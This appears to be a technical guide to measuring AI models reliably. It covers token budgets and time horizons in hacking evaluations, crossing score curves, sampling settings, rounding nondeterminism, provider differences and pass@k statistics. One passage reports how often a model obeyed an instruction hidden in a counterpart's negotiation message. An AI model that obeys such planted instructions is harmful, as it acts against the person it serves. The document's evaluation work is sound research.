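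AISI's summary says newer models benefit disproportionately from extra tokens. The paper's results support this for the hacking challenges, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, where newer models' curves rose more steeply once the models began to solve tasks. On the other three benchmarks, steepness had little relation to release date. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from MIRI, an institute that studies risks from advanced AI, found that the largest useful budget grows over time but the gain per token shows no consistent trend.

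### The 2.5 million token cap

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) used a much smaller budget to track progress in hacking, allowing every model 2.5 million tokens per task. It estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, called the model's *time horizon*. With this budget, AISI had estimated in February that the leading models' time horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded that trend.

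The cap keeps results comparable over time. If AISI had given each new model a larger budget, part of the increase in the measured horizon would have come from the extra tokens. The cap also keeps some tasks difficult enough to measure a horizon, because without it the newest models succeed too often.

A token cap can keep tests difficult only for a limited time. Even with the cap, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks in every trial. AISI has since built harder tests. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both models solved its hardest simulated network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

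A fixed token cap mostly hides performance on long tasks. Across 78 of its own hacking tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, AISI found that agents need more tokens for tasks that would take a human longer. A cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and a long time horizon depends on those tasks. The Last Ones would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model in AISI's tests completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

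Raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million increases the estimated horizon of the leading models from about 2 hours to about 14. The 14-hour figure should be treated with caution because it exceeds the length of the longest task in the suite, which was 12 hours as of May. A larger budget also makes progress appear faster. For models released over the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens, so a horizon that doubles every three months at the lower budget would double about every eight weeks at the higher one.

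The 2.5-million-token results are useful for ranking models at that budget but are a poor guide to what an attacker could do, because a larger budget isn't expensive. AISI's trials with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Lecture slides from Stanford (2026) contrast typical safety evaluation budgets of under $100 with the $10 million a state could easily spend.

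### When two curves cross

A *score-against-budget curve* shows the success rate at each budget. If two models' curves cross, neither model is better at every budget.

Suppose Model A solves 40% of items with 1 million tokens and gains 10 points with each tenfold increase. Model B solves 30% but gains 30 points each time.

| Tokens per trial | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 40% | 30% |
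| 3.2 million | 45% | 45% |
| 10 million | 50% | 60% |

An evaluator who stops at 1 million tokens reports that A leads by 10 points, while one who stops at 10 million reports that B leads by 10 points, and both results are correct for the budget used.

*Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (Guedes de Souza and Panisson, 2026) measured such crossings with four open models at caps from 64 to 4,096 tokens. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama-3.3 70B led GPT-OSS 20B by 62.4% to 48.6% at 256 tokens. By 1,024 tokens, GPT-OSS reached 92.3%, at least 12 points ahead of every other model. These caps are tiny by current standards, but the mechanism doesn't depend on their size.

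Unfinished answers explain some of the reversals. On MATH-500, a harder mathematics test, GPT-OSS led at 4,096 tokens when unfinished answers counted as wrong, but Qwen-3 32B led on the items that all four models finished. Qwen writes long reasoning before it answers, so it did well when it finished but ran out of tokens more often. The first ranking is more useful to someone with a strict limit on response length. The second measures mathematical ability better, though it leaves out the items that any model failed to finish, which are probably the harder ones.

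The same study reports items that a model got right at one cap and wrong at a higher one, and attributes this to overthinking. But a cap only cuts text off, so a model that finishes within 1,024 tokens should write the same answer when 4,096 are available, unless the prompt mentions the limit. Ordinary variation between calls may be a simpler explanation for at least some of the changed answers, since outputs can differ even at temperature zero, the setting used for every model.

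Training can also make curves cross. *Budget Internalization* (2026) found that training small models under a fixed token limit made them more accurate within that limit but reduced their gains from larger budgets.

Evaluators can plot the curve up to a given budget from one set of trials, as the AISI study did. They run every trial with that budget, record how many tokens it had used when it first succeeded, and count how many trials had succeeded by 1 million tokens, 2 million and so on. The results don't show how the agent would do with a larger budget. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of security agents, warns that DeepSeek v4 Pro's nearly flat curve doesn't rule out gains from extra budget, because the original trials had a low cap. METR adds that an agent told it has 10 million tokens may spend the first million differently from one told it has only 1 million.

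Full curves for hard tasks still take many tokens to measure. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* (Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues) found that 20 runs cut off at 1 million tokens were enough to tell successive model generations apart, while the full evaluation used 5 runs on 107 tasks with 50 million tokens each. But the short runs can't reliably predict which new tasks a new model will solve, which may be the main question for a safety evaluation.

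### Equal tokens, equal cost or equal time

Comparing models at the same token budget is simple and doesn't depend on prices or server speed. But models divide text into tokens differently, and a million tokens from one model may cost several times as much as a million from another.

In the example above, suppose a million tokens cost $1 with Model A and $3 with Model B. Suppose also that A gets through 8 million tokens an hour and B through 2 million. The basis of comparison then decides the winner:

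| Equal limit | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million tokens | 50% | 60% |
| $10 | 50% (10 million tokens) | 46% (3.3 million tokens) |
| 1 hour | 49% (8 million tokens) | 39% (2 million tokens) |

Comparing models at equal cost is useful to buyers. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) gave five models budgets of $1, $5, $10 and $50 per task and converted the money into tokens at each model's prices. Expensive models such as Claude Fable 5 got very few tokens at the low budgets, which reduced their scores the most. Such a ranking can change whenever a provider changes its prices. The conversion also assumed that 90% of tokens would be input, which won't be true of every agent.

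Tokens may account for only a small part of an evaluation's cost. In METR's *Expenditure Horizon* (2026), agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model, and the computers used for their experiments accounted for about 70–90% of the cost of most trials. Comparing agents at equal token budgets would have ignored most of the spending.

A larger budget can also raise the cost of each success. The security firm Irregular, which worked with AISI on the March study, proposes dividing the cost of all attempts by the number of successes. If ten trials at $2 each produce one success, that success costs $20. Ten trials at $6 each with five successes cost $12 per success, and ten at $15 each with six successes cost $25. A company that can check the results might choose the middle budget, while an evaluator looking for the limit of a model's ability would keep raising it.

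Giving each system equal time suits work with a deadline, such as responding to a cyberattack. Equal-time comparisons are the hardest to reproduce, because the number of tokens a model uses in an hour depends on the speed of the provider's servers. They also favour systems that run several attempts at once, an approach the Stanford slides describe as faster but less compute-efficient.

That loss of efficiency doesn't always occur. McFadyen and colleagues divided the same total budget among ten independent attempts and counted an item as solved if any attempt succeeded. Compared with one long attempt, this raised the average score on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath, the average rose only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and some of the newest models did worse.

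### Trying again after a wrong answer

An agent that retries after learning its answer was wrong has information that a single attempt doesn't provide. On four-option questions, a model that guesses at random will score 25% on average with one attempt. If it learns after each guess whether it was right, and never repeats a wrong answer, it will reach 100% by the fourth attempt. The AISI study left out the multiple-choice questions in Humanity's Last Exam for this reason.

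Feedback made a large difference even on the questions without listed options. The models solved about 24% of these with their first submission. Repeated submissions raised this to about 33% without feedback and about 50% with it. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gain was 12.7 points without feedback and 16.0 with it. Feedback had no statistically clear benefit on the other three benchmarks.

The higher score measures whether the model can eventually find an answer with the help of a perfect checker. *Inference Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025), a Microsoft study, gave models feedback and further attempts to test how well they use that feedback. Each new attempt can build on the last, unlike in pass@k, where the trials are independent.

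Such a test is realistic when the real task also has a way to check answers. A programmer can run the tests again, and an attacker can see whether a password worked. A doctor who asks a model for a diagnosis usually has no such check, so a success rate that depends on the model being told "wrong" several times would overstate the model's usefulness.

If the scorer accepts any correct answer among several submissions, a model can succeed more easily than with a single attempt, even without feedback. A user given those answers would have to know which one to believe. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last submission in these trials, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The drop was sharpest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

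The submission rule also affects how much a larger budget appears to help, since a model can use extra tokens to make extra guesses. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain from the typical budget to the largest one was 15.5 points when the model was told its answer was wrong and 8.3 points without that feedback. On FrontierMath, the gains were 11.9 points with feedback and 11.4 without, so feedback made little difference to the gain there.

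## Sampling settings, random seeds and why outputs still differ

Two trials with the same prompt, tools and token budget can still produce different text, usually because the server draws tokens at random by design. Outputs can also differ after an evaluator turns this randomness off, because of rounding in the server's arithmetic or because a provider runs the model differently.

### How temperature, top-p and top-k work

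Before each token, the model computes a score for every candidate. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of candidate i, T is the temperature, and the sum covers all the candidates. Suppose there are only three, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1, their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the first candidate's probability is 7.39 / 11.11, or about 67%. At temperature 0.5, the division doubles the scores to 4, 2 and 0, and the first candidate's probability rises to 87%. (Some rows below don't add up to 100% because of rounding.)

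| Temperature | Score 2 | Score 1 | Score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51% | 31% | 19% |
| 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 87% | 12% | 2% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

At temperature zero, the sampling formula would divide by zero, so the software skips it and picks the most likely token. Researchers call this *greedy decoding*.

Real models choose among many thousands of tokens, so the small probabilities of poor candidates add up. If poor candidates hold a combined 0.1% of the probability at each step, a 1,000-token answer has a 63% chance of containing at least one. Two settings remove unlikely candidates before the software draws a token. *Top-k* keeps only the k most likely candidates. *Top-p* keeps candidates in order from most to least likely until their probabilities add up to at least p. The software then rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 100%.

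In the example at temperature 1, a top-k of 2 removes the third candidate and leaves the others with 73% and 27%. A top-p of 0.95 removes nothing, because the first two candidates add up to only 91%. At temperature 0.5 they add up to 98%, so the same top-p removes the third candidate, at least in software that applies the temperature first. A reader therefore needs the temperature to interpret a top-p value.

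Another setting limits the length of a single response. Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, lists the limits behind its official scores in *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*. Moonshot allowed 98,304 tokens per response on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, and 16,384 on a test of reading text in images. An evaluator who used the smaller limit for both tests would cut off long mathematical solutions before they reached an answer.

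### Choosing a temperature

Users seldom run a model at temperature zero, so a score measured at that setting may not describe what they get. Some developers of reasoning models also advise against it, because a model that always takes the most likely token can get stuck repeating itself. It appeals to evaluators because it seems to remove randomness, which would make one trial per item enough.

The alternative is to use the developer's recommended values and average several trials. Moonshot ran its official tests at temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.95, and averaged 32 attempts per problem on AIME 2025. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models and providers, uses the developer's recommended temperature if there is one and otherwise 0.6 for reasoning models, according to its *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology*. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*,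 also recommend random sampling with multiple runs and error bars for anyone with the resources to do it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to justify the temperature they choose but doesn't prescribe one.

Developers recommend different values, so this policy may put two models at different temperatures. Using the same temperature for both wouldn't necessarily be fairer, because it wouldn't make their outputs equally random. The formula divides the scores by T, so a model that scores three candidates 4, 2 and 0 has the same probabilities at temperature 1 as a model that scores them 2, 1 and 0 has at temperature 0.5.

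Some commercial models don't let evaluators change the temperature. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, its API accepted only the default temperature of 1. Anthropic's Claude 4 models didn't allow a changed temperature while extended thinking was on. Evaluators using such a model can only run several trials and report that the default applied.

### Different things called a seed

Above temperature zero, a seed can make the random draws repeatable. But in papers, "seed" can mean any of several numbers, so "we ran three seeds" can describe quite different experiments.

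| Seed | What it controls | Where it appears | Standard deviation of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling seed | The random draws of tokens | Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?* | At most 1.3 points over 3 runs |
| Task seed | How the software sets up the tasks | Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-Speedrun* | 1.8 points over 5 runs |
| Training seed | Starting weights and order of the training data | Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* | 4.4 points over 3 trained models |
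| Label | Nothing | Any numbered list of repeats | Whatever ordinary repeats produce |

The models and tests differ, so the last column doesn't show which kind of seed matters most in general.

Liu tested models that negotiate refunds, bills and sales for a person. One seed generated the scenarios, and others controlled the token draws. Two of the models ran all 1,435 test scenarios three times with different sampling seeds, and their overall success rates hardly changed. The share of cases in which Qwen3.5-9B obeyed an instruction hidden in the other side's message varied much more, at 57%, 46% and 47%. Only one scenario in seven contains such an instruction, so each of these rates is based on at most about 205 scenarios.

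Aggarwal and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra five times on 50 computer tasks and changed only the task seed. The model scored 91.6% four times and 87.6% once, and 48 of the 50 tasks received the same score in every run. The other two tasks account for the lower score, since each is worth two percentage points. OpenAI's servers presumably also sampled different tokens in each run, so the spread can't be attributed to the task seed alone.

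Changing the training seed produces a different model. Kirouane and Petrocheilos fine-tuned models to reason in Greek and compared training data and methods. They also trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, and tested each resulting model with greedy decoding. The scores were 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. This 7.7-point range was larger than any effect of data or method they had measured. The lowest-scoring model left out the requested answer line in 41% of its responses, compared with 10% and 3% for the others, so formatting may explain part of its lower score. An evaluator who tests only one finished model can't measure this variation, however many sampling seeds they use.

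Many methods for storing a model's weights in fewer bits also use a seed, which selects the small random sample of text used to fit the compressed weights. *MatGPTQ* (2026) compresses each model three times, each time with a different *calibration seed*, tests each version once and reports the averages.

Sometimes a seed is only a label. If an evaluator calls a commercial model five times and names the results "seed 0" to "seed 4", but the numbers never reach the provider's sampler, the results are ordinary repeats. They are still useful, but nobody can recreate "seed 3" from its number.

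Even a real sampling seed doesn't guarantee the same text, because it repeats the random draws but rounding errors can still change the probabilities slightly. In the example with three candidates, the first has a probability of 66.52%, so the sampler picks it if the number drawn between 0 and 1 is below 0.6652. If the draw is 0.6651 and a rounding error has lowered the probability to 66.50%, the sampler picks the second candidate instead. Liu reports that reruns with the same seeds could differ for this kind of reason.

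### Why outputs differ at temperature zero

Rounding errors also explain why greedy decoding isn't fully repeatable. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) gives the clearest account of how these errors arise.

Computers store most numbers in a model with a limited number of digits and round after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the sum. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Thinking Machines Lab shuffled eight numbers 10,000 times, added them up after each shuffle, and got 102 different totals, although the exact total is zero.

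The order of addition depends on the *batch size*, the number of requests a server processes together. Every value inside a model is a sum of many products. In a large batch, there are enough sums to keep all the chip's cores busy, so each core can compute whole sums by itself. In a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the software may split each sum into parts, compute them on different cores, and add the partial results. This groups the same numbers differently, which changes the rounding.

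The batch size depends on other people's traffic. A request may share the server with three others at night and sixty at noon, and the person who sent it cannot see or control this.

The calculations in a typical language model server are repeatable when the batch is identical, but the batch changes from one request to the next. Many people instead blame parallel hardware, reasoning that the cores finish in an unpredictable order, so the additions do too. But when Thinking Machines Lab repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same GPU, the type of chip that runs most models, it got exactly the same result each time.

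Other parts of the server can also change the calculation. *Vosti* (2026) lists several, including splitting a long prompt into chunks, reusing stored results from an earlier request, and letting a faster method draft several tokens for the model to check. Software that adds numbers in a fixed order is therefore not enough to guarantee identical outputs if the rest of the system gives it different inputs.

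Most of these differences are too small to matter because one candidate is clearly ahead, but they matter when two are almost tied. Yuan and colleagues show a case where a model's next word was either "know" or "have". In one setup "know" led by 49.75% to 43.91%, and in the other "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. Greedy decoding therefore picked a different word in each setup, and the rest of the output followed from that word.

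To measure how often this happens, Thinking Machines Lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero, with 1,000 tokens per answer. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

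The company then replaced the relevant parts of the software with *batch-invariant kernels*. A kernel is a small program that does one kind of calculation on the chip, and a batch-invariant one adds the numbers for each request in the same order whatever the batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the software ran more slowly. In a separate test with a smaller model and 1,000 short answers, the default software took 26 seconds, the first batch-invariant version took 55, and an improved one took 42.

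### How much rounding changes a score

Different outputs can still get the same score, since both birthplaces above are correct. To measure the effect on benchmarks, Yuan and colleagues ran four small models with greedy decoding in 12 setups, covering every combination of two GPU types, two GPU counts (two or four) and three batch sizes (8, 16 and 32).

They also varied the *numerical precision*, the number of bits in which the computer stores each value. BF16 and FP16 both use 16 bits, but BF16 reserves fewer of them for the digits and rounds more coarsely. FP32 uses 32 bits. The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 setups, in percentage points:

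| Model | AIME 2024, BF16 | AIME 2024, FP32 | MATH-500, BF16 | MATH-500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The paper's headline figure of "up to 9% variation in accuracy" is the first number in this table. It is a standard deviation, so the gap between the best and worst setups must have been wider. But AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points, and a standard deviation of 9.15 points is less than three problems. On the 500 problems of MATH-500, the same model's score had a standard deviation of about 1 point.

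In BF16, more than 90% of this model's MATH-500 answers differed at some point between setups, compared with 2.2% in FP32. Since the score barely changed, most of the differing answers must have reached the same result or had offsetting effects on the score. Rounding errors have more chances to change the outcome for the first two models in the table because they are reasoning models, which write much longer answers and often have two candidate tokens with nearly equal probabilities.

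For the first model on AIME, scores varied at least as much under greedy decoding as they would have under random sampling. If a typical item's result has a variance of 0.1, the score from one sampled run of 30 items has a standard deviation of √(0.1 / 30), or 5.8 percentage points. An evaluator who chose temperature zero to get a stable score on this test would not have got one, and could not have detected the instability from a single run.

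Yuan and colleagues argue that precision also affects averages over many sampled runs, but their evidence is weaker here. They sampled at temperature 0.7 and compared the averages from six setups. For the same model on AIME in BF16, the averages had a standard deviation of 1.7 points with 16 runs per setup and 0.4 with 64. With the variance assumed above, chance alone would produce standard deviations of about 1.4 and 0.7. With 64 runs, the FP32 averages varied more than the BF16 ones. Averaging seems to have removed most of any effect precision had.

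FP32 roughly doubles the memory and time a model needs. Yuan and colleagues propose LayerCast, which stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits for each calculation. It was almost as repeatable as full FP32 and used 34% less memory. They didn't test any model above 70 billion parameters, so the size of these effects in the largest current models is uncertain.

### What inference software offers now

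Evaluators who run a model on their own machines can now get repeatable output with vLLM, a widely used program for running models. It has a mode that makes the output independent of batch size and request order. According to vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, the feature is still in beta. It works on NVIDIA GPUs from the A100 generation onwards and on some AMD and Intel chips. The developers have tested it on models including DeepSeek-V3.1, gpt-oss-120b and many versions of Qwen and Llama.

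SGLang, a rival program, has a similar mode, described in *Deterministic Inference*, which also works above temperature zero. Every request in this mode gets a sampling seed of 42 by default, so sending the same prompt ten times produces ten identical answers. An evaluator who wants ten different trials has to supply ten different seeds. SGLang also accepts a sampling seed in its normal mode, but only the deterministic mode adds the batch-invariant calculations.

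Repeatable output now adds less time. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a slowdown of about 34% for SGLang, compared with 61.5% for Thinking Machines Lab's improved version (42 seconds instead of 26). On a shared server, asking for repeatable output can also slow down other users' requests. *LLM-42* measured a case in which a single such request forced a whole batch onto slower kernels and cut the batch's throughput by 56%.

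*LLM-42* (2026) proposes generating tokens quickly in the usual way, then checking them with a calculation of fixed shape. If the check produces a different token, the server resumes from that point. Only requests that must have repeatable output need this extra computation. *CoRun* (2026) instead pads each batch so the calculation always has the same shape. In its measurements, checking works well when few requests need repeatable output, and padding is faster when all of them do. Padding may therefore suit evaluators better, since a server that runs only an evaluation usually needs every output to be repeatable.

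Thinking Machines Lab notes that even in a deterministic mode, a different GPU or software version may give a different result, so two teams with different hardware can still get different text. Evaluators who use a commercial model over the internet can use a deterministic mode only if the provider offers one.

### The same model from different providers

When a developer publishes a model's weights, twenty or more companies may offer the model. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, counted 23 providers for DeepSeek-V3/R1 in late 2025. They found that providers of the same model differed in context length, supported request formats and how they reported errors. They didn't compare the quality of the answers.

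Epoch AI tested the open model GLM-4.6 at 15 providers and found much larger differences than rounding would cause. According to The Decoder's summary, *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, the model's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, was around 80% at the best providers and below 40% at the worst. The causes included rate limits, empty or shortened responses, lower token limits than advertised, and settings that the provider passed on incorrectly. In *Why benchmarking is hard*, Epoch AI calls bugs and instability at providers the biggest source of evaluation errors.

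Much of that gap probably has little to do with the model's knowledge of science. If a provider returns nothing for 30% of the questions and the evaluator marks them wrong, a model that answers 80% of the rest correctly will score 56%. Reading a few dozen failed responses would reveal the problem.

Differences in *quantisation* are harder to notice. Quantisation means storing a model's weights in fewer bits, which makes the model cheaper to run but sometimes less accurate. In *Token Arena*, Gao, Wang and Yu (2026) compared 19 services that offered gpt-oss-120b. The six that used an 8-bit format averaged 5.5 points lower on MATH-500 and 9 points lower on AIME 2025 than the 13 they classed as 16-bit.

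This is weak evidence about quantisation. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, and the paper gives the largest gap on it as 9.5 points in one place and 12.5 in another. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b with most of its weights already in a 4-bit format, so a 16-bit copy can't be more precise than the original. Some of the gap may come from other differences between the services.

Even a model's name and stated precision don't identify it completely. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) compared two downloadable builds of Llama-3.2-1B, a tiny model by current standards. Both were in 16-bit form, before any further compression. When asked to define 429 words, the two builds gave identical definitions for only 63.

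A faulty *chat template* can degrade outputs more than quantisation does. The template is the pattern of special markers that turns a conversation into the single stream of tokens the model reads. If a provider omits or misplaces a marker, the model receives text in a format that was not in its training data. The programmer Simon Willison points out that developers often publish weights with loose instructions for one platform and leave others to work out the rest. Tool use is especially vulnerable because models learn exact conventions for requesting a tool.

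For example, vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* reports that Moonshot's Kimi K2 made thousands of tool requests on the company's own service without a single formatting error, but came close to this standard on vLLM only after debugging. An agent evaluation on a faulty installation would have counted the resulting formatting errors as the model's failures. Moonshot has since released the Kimi Vendor Verifier, a free tool that lets users test whether a provider runs its models correctly.

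Providers also change their services without changing the model's name. In *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies*, the newsletter writer ndurner cites an analysis in which gpt-oss-120b on Amazon Bedrock scored 6.3 points below the leading provider on GPQA Diamond and about 10 points below on AIME 2025. Later figures for the service were higher. Evaluations run before and after the improvement would give different scores, even though both used the same model from the same provider.

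The International Network suggests comparing results from the small exploratory set with the developer's published scores and investigating any substantial discrepancy. It recommends 2 to 5 items for that set, which can reveal empty responses or a broken template but are too few to detect a moderate loss of accuracy. If the published score is 80%, a check with 200 items has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or 2.8 percentage points, which is small enough to notice a drop of 10 points but not one of 3. The comparison also needs to use the developer's temperature, token limits and prompt, because a difference in settings could otherwise look like a fault at the provider.

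Using the developer's own service avoids most of these problems, but the results may not be what the evaluator needs. A company that plans to buy the model from another provider has to know how well that provider's version works, including its faults.

### What exact repetition can't do

Replaying a saved seed reproduces a score but doesn't make it a better estimate, as in the four-item example earlier. If a model has a 60% chance of solving each of 100 items, the score from one run has a standard error of 4.9 points, and replaying that run doesn't reduce it. Ten runs with different seeds would reduce the standard error to 1.5 points, and a deterministic mode would let someone else repeat all ten.

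Temperature zero gives each item a fixed mark of 0 or 1, even if the model would solve that item half the time at its recommended settings. That mark may depend on a near tie between tokens early in the answer, and a different GPU could break the tie the other way.

Using the same seed for two prompts or two models doesn't make chance affect them in the same way. Once their outputs differ by one token, the sampler applies the same random numbers to different candidate tokens.

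Exact repetition is most useful for finding faults. If an evaluator reorganises an evaluation's code and every output stays identical, the change did no harm. If one trial in a thousand crashes the scorer, the evaluator can replay that trial until they find the cause.

For estimating average performance, the extra computing time is usually better used for more trials. At the speeds Thinking Machines Lab measured, ten runs with its improved batch-invariant software take as long as sixteen ordinary runs. In the example with 100 items, the standard error is 1.5 points with ten runs and 1.2 with sixteen, though nobody could reproduce the ordinary runs word for word.

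## How much scores vary between identical agent runs

Two attempts by an agent at the same item can diverge at any step, because each command the agent runs changes what it reads next. Evaluators have to run the same configuration many times to measure how much attempts differ. Teams that have done this report results ranging from nearly identical runs to differences between runs that are larger than those between rival agents.

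### Ten runs each on 500 coding items

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran twelve configurations ten times each on the 500 items of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 trials. They tested three open models: Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview (a version of Qwen3-32B with extra training for coding agents) and Mistral's larger Devstral-2. They ran each model in two scaffolds, the minimal nano-agent and the more elaborate R2E-Gym, and at two temperatures, zero and a recommended value (0.6 for Qwen3-32B, 1.0 for DeepSWE-preview and 0.2 for Devstral-2). The table shows the mean score over ten runs and the run-to-run standard deviation in percentage points.

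| Model and scaffold | Recommended temperature | Temperature zero |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 16.4% ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 63.8% ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

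The standard deviations range from 0.7 to 1.8 points, and the gap between the best and worst of ten runs ranges from 2.2 to 6.0 points. Ten draws from a bell curve span about three standard deviations on average, so these gaps are roughly as expected, and more runs would probably have widened them. With a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points, two single runs of the same configuration will differ by at least 2 points about a third of the time. If a developer changes a prompt, reruns the benchmark once and sees a 2-point gain, the gain is therefore only weak evidence that the new prompt is better.

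Setting the temperature to zero didn't reduce the spread for any model in either scaffold, because rounding on the server is enough to make identical runs diverge. The standard deviation was higher at temperature zero in four of the six cases. But ten runs measure a standard deviation only to within about a quarter of its value, so even the rise from 0.7 to 1.2 could be chance.

One model, DeepSWE-preview, did score much lower with greedy decoding, falling from 31.4% to 20.4% in nano-agent and from 34.4% to 19.2% in R2E-Gym, far more than chance would explain. Bjarnason and colleagues conclude that random sampling helps this model explore. It may instead get stuck repeating itself under greedy decoding, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

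Some teams now routinely repeat their runs. Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Recipes for Agentic Models*, fine-tuned a small model on different sets of training tasks and tested each version three times on three benchmarks of about 100 items. The version trained on tasks rewritten in one way scored 24.3% on a sample of SWE-bench Verified, against 20.7% for the version trained on the original tasks. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the gap could be chance. The same rewrite did worse on the other two benchmarks, and the team kept the original tasks.

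### How two trials come apart

Bjarnason and colleagues compared pairs of transcripts token by token to find where trials diverge. The first difference typically came within the first 1% of the transcript. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median first difference was at the 5th token after the prompt at temperature 1.0, and greedy decoding (temperature zero) delayed it only to the 56th.

One example comes from Django, a widely used program for building websites. The task is to make a small addition to a class called Paginator so that a programmer can loop over its pages directly. Two trials of Qwen3-32B at temperature zero began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning. At token 94, one continued with a plan to search for the Paginator class, and the other with a plan to check the Django source code.

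In the first trial, the agent guessed the location of the class and searched only that file. It found the right file but put the new code in the wrong place, which broke the file's syntax, and it failed. In the second trial, the agent searched the whole directory around the file, read more of the surrounding code, found the right place and solved the item.

One pair of trials can't prove that the wording at token 94 decided the outcome, because the trials had many later chances to differ. A stronger test would resume each trial from that point many times and compare the success rates. But the example shows how a trivial difference can grow in an agent. Once the two trials sent different searches, they received different results, and the model worked from different information from then on.

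Both scaffolds kept the whole conversation in view, so the study doesn't measure whether context compaction adds to the variation.

### pass@1, pass@k and pass^k

A mean score doesn't show whether a model solves the same items every time. The three measures from the four-item example at the start can show this when an evaluator reports them together. Suppose a model solves a given item with probability p in each trial, independently of its other trials. Then:

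- pass@1 is the average of p over all items.
- pass@k is the average of 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, because the model misses an item only if all k trials fail.
- pass^k is the average of pᵏ, because all k trials must succeed.

If a model solves half of a benchmark's items with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.3, its pass@1 is (0.9 + 0.3) / 2, or 60%. With five trials per item, it almost always solves an easier item at least once, and it solves a harder item at least once with probability 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, so pass@5, the average, is about 92%. All five trials succeed with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%, on an easier item and 0.3⁵, or 0.2%, on a harder one, so pass^5 is about 30%.

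Other models could have the same pass@1 and very different results on the other two measures:

| Probability of solving an item | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on three fifths of the items, 0% on the rest | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 90% on half of the items, 30% on the rest | 60% | 92% | 30% |
| 60% on every item | 60% | 99% | 8% |

This is why nobody can calculate pass@5 from pass@1 alone. The calculation needs results for each item.

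In practice, the evaluator doesn't know p and has to estimate the measures from m trials per item, of which c succeeded. The standard estimators count combinations. Writing C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a:

pass@k = average over items of 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = average over items of C(c, k) / C(m, k)

If a model solves an item in 6 of 10 trials, 6 of the 252 possible sets of five trials contain only successes, so the item counts as 6/252, or 2.4%, in the average for pass^5. Every set contains at least one success, because only four trials failed, so the item counts as 100% for pass@5.

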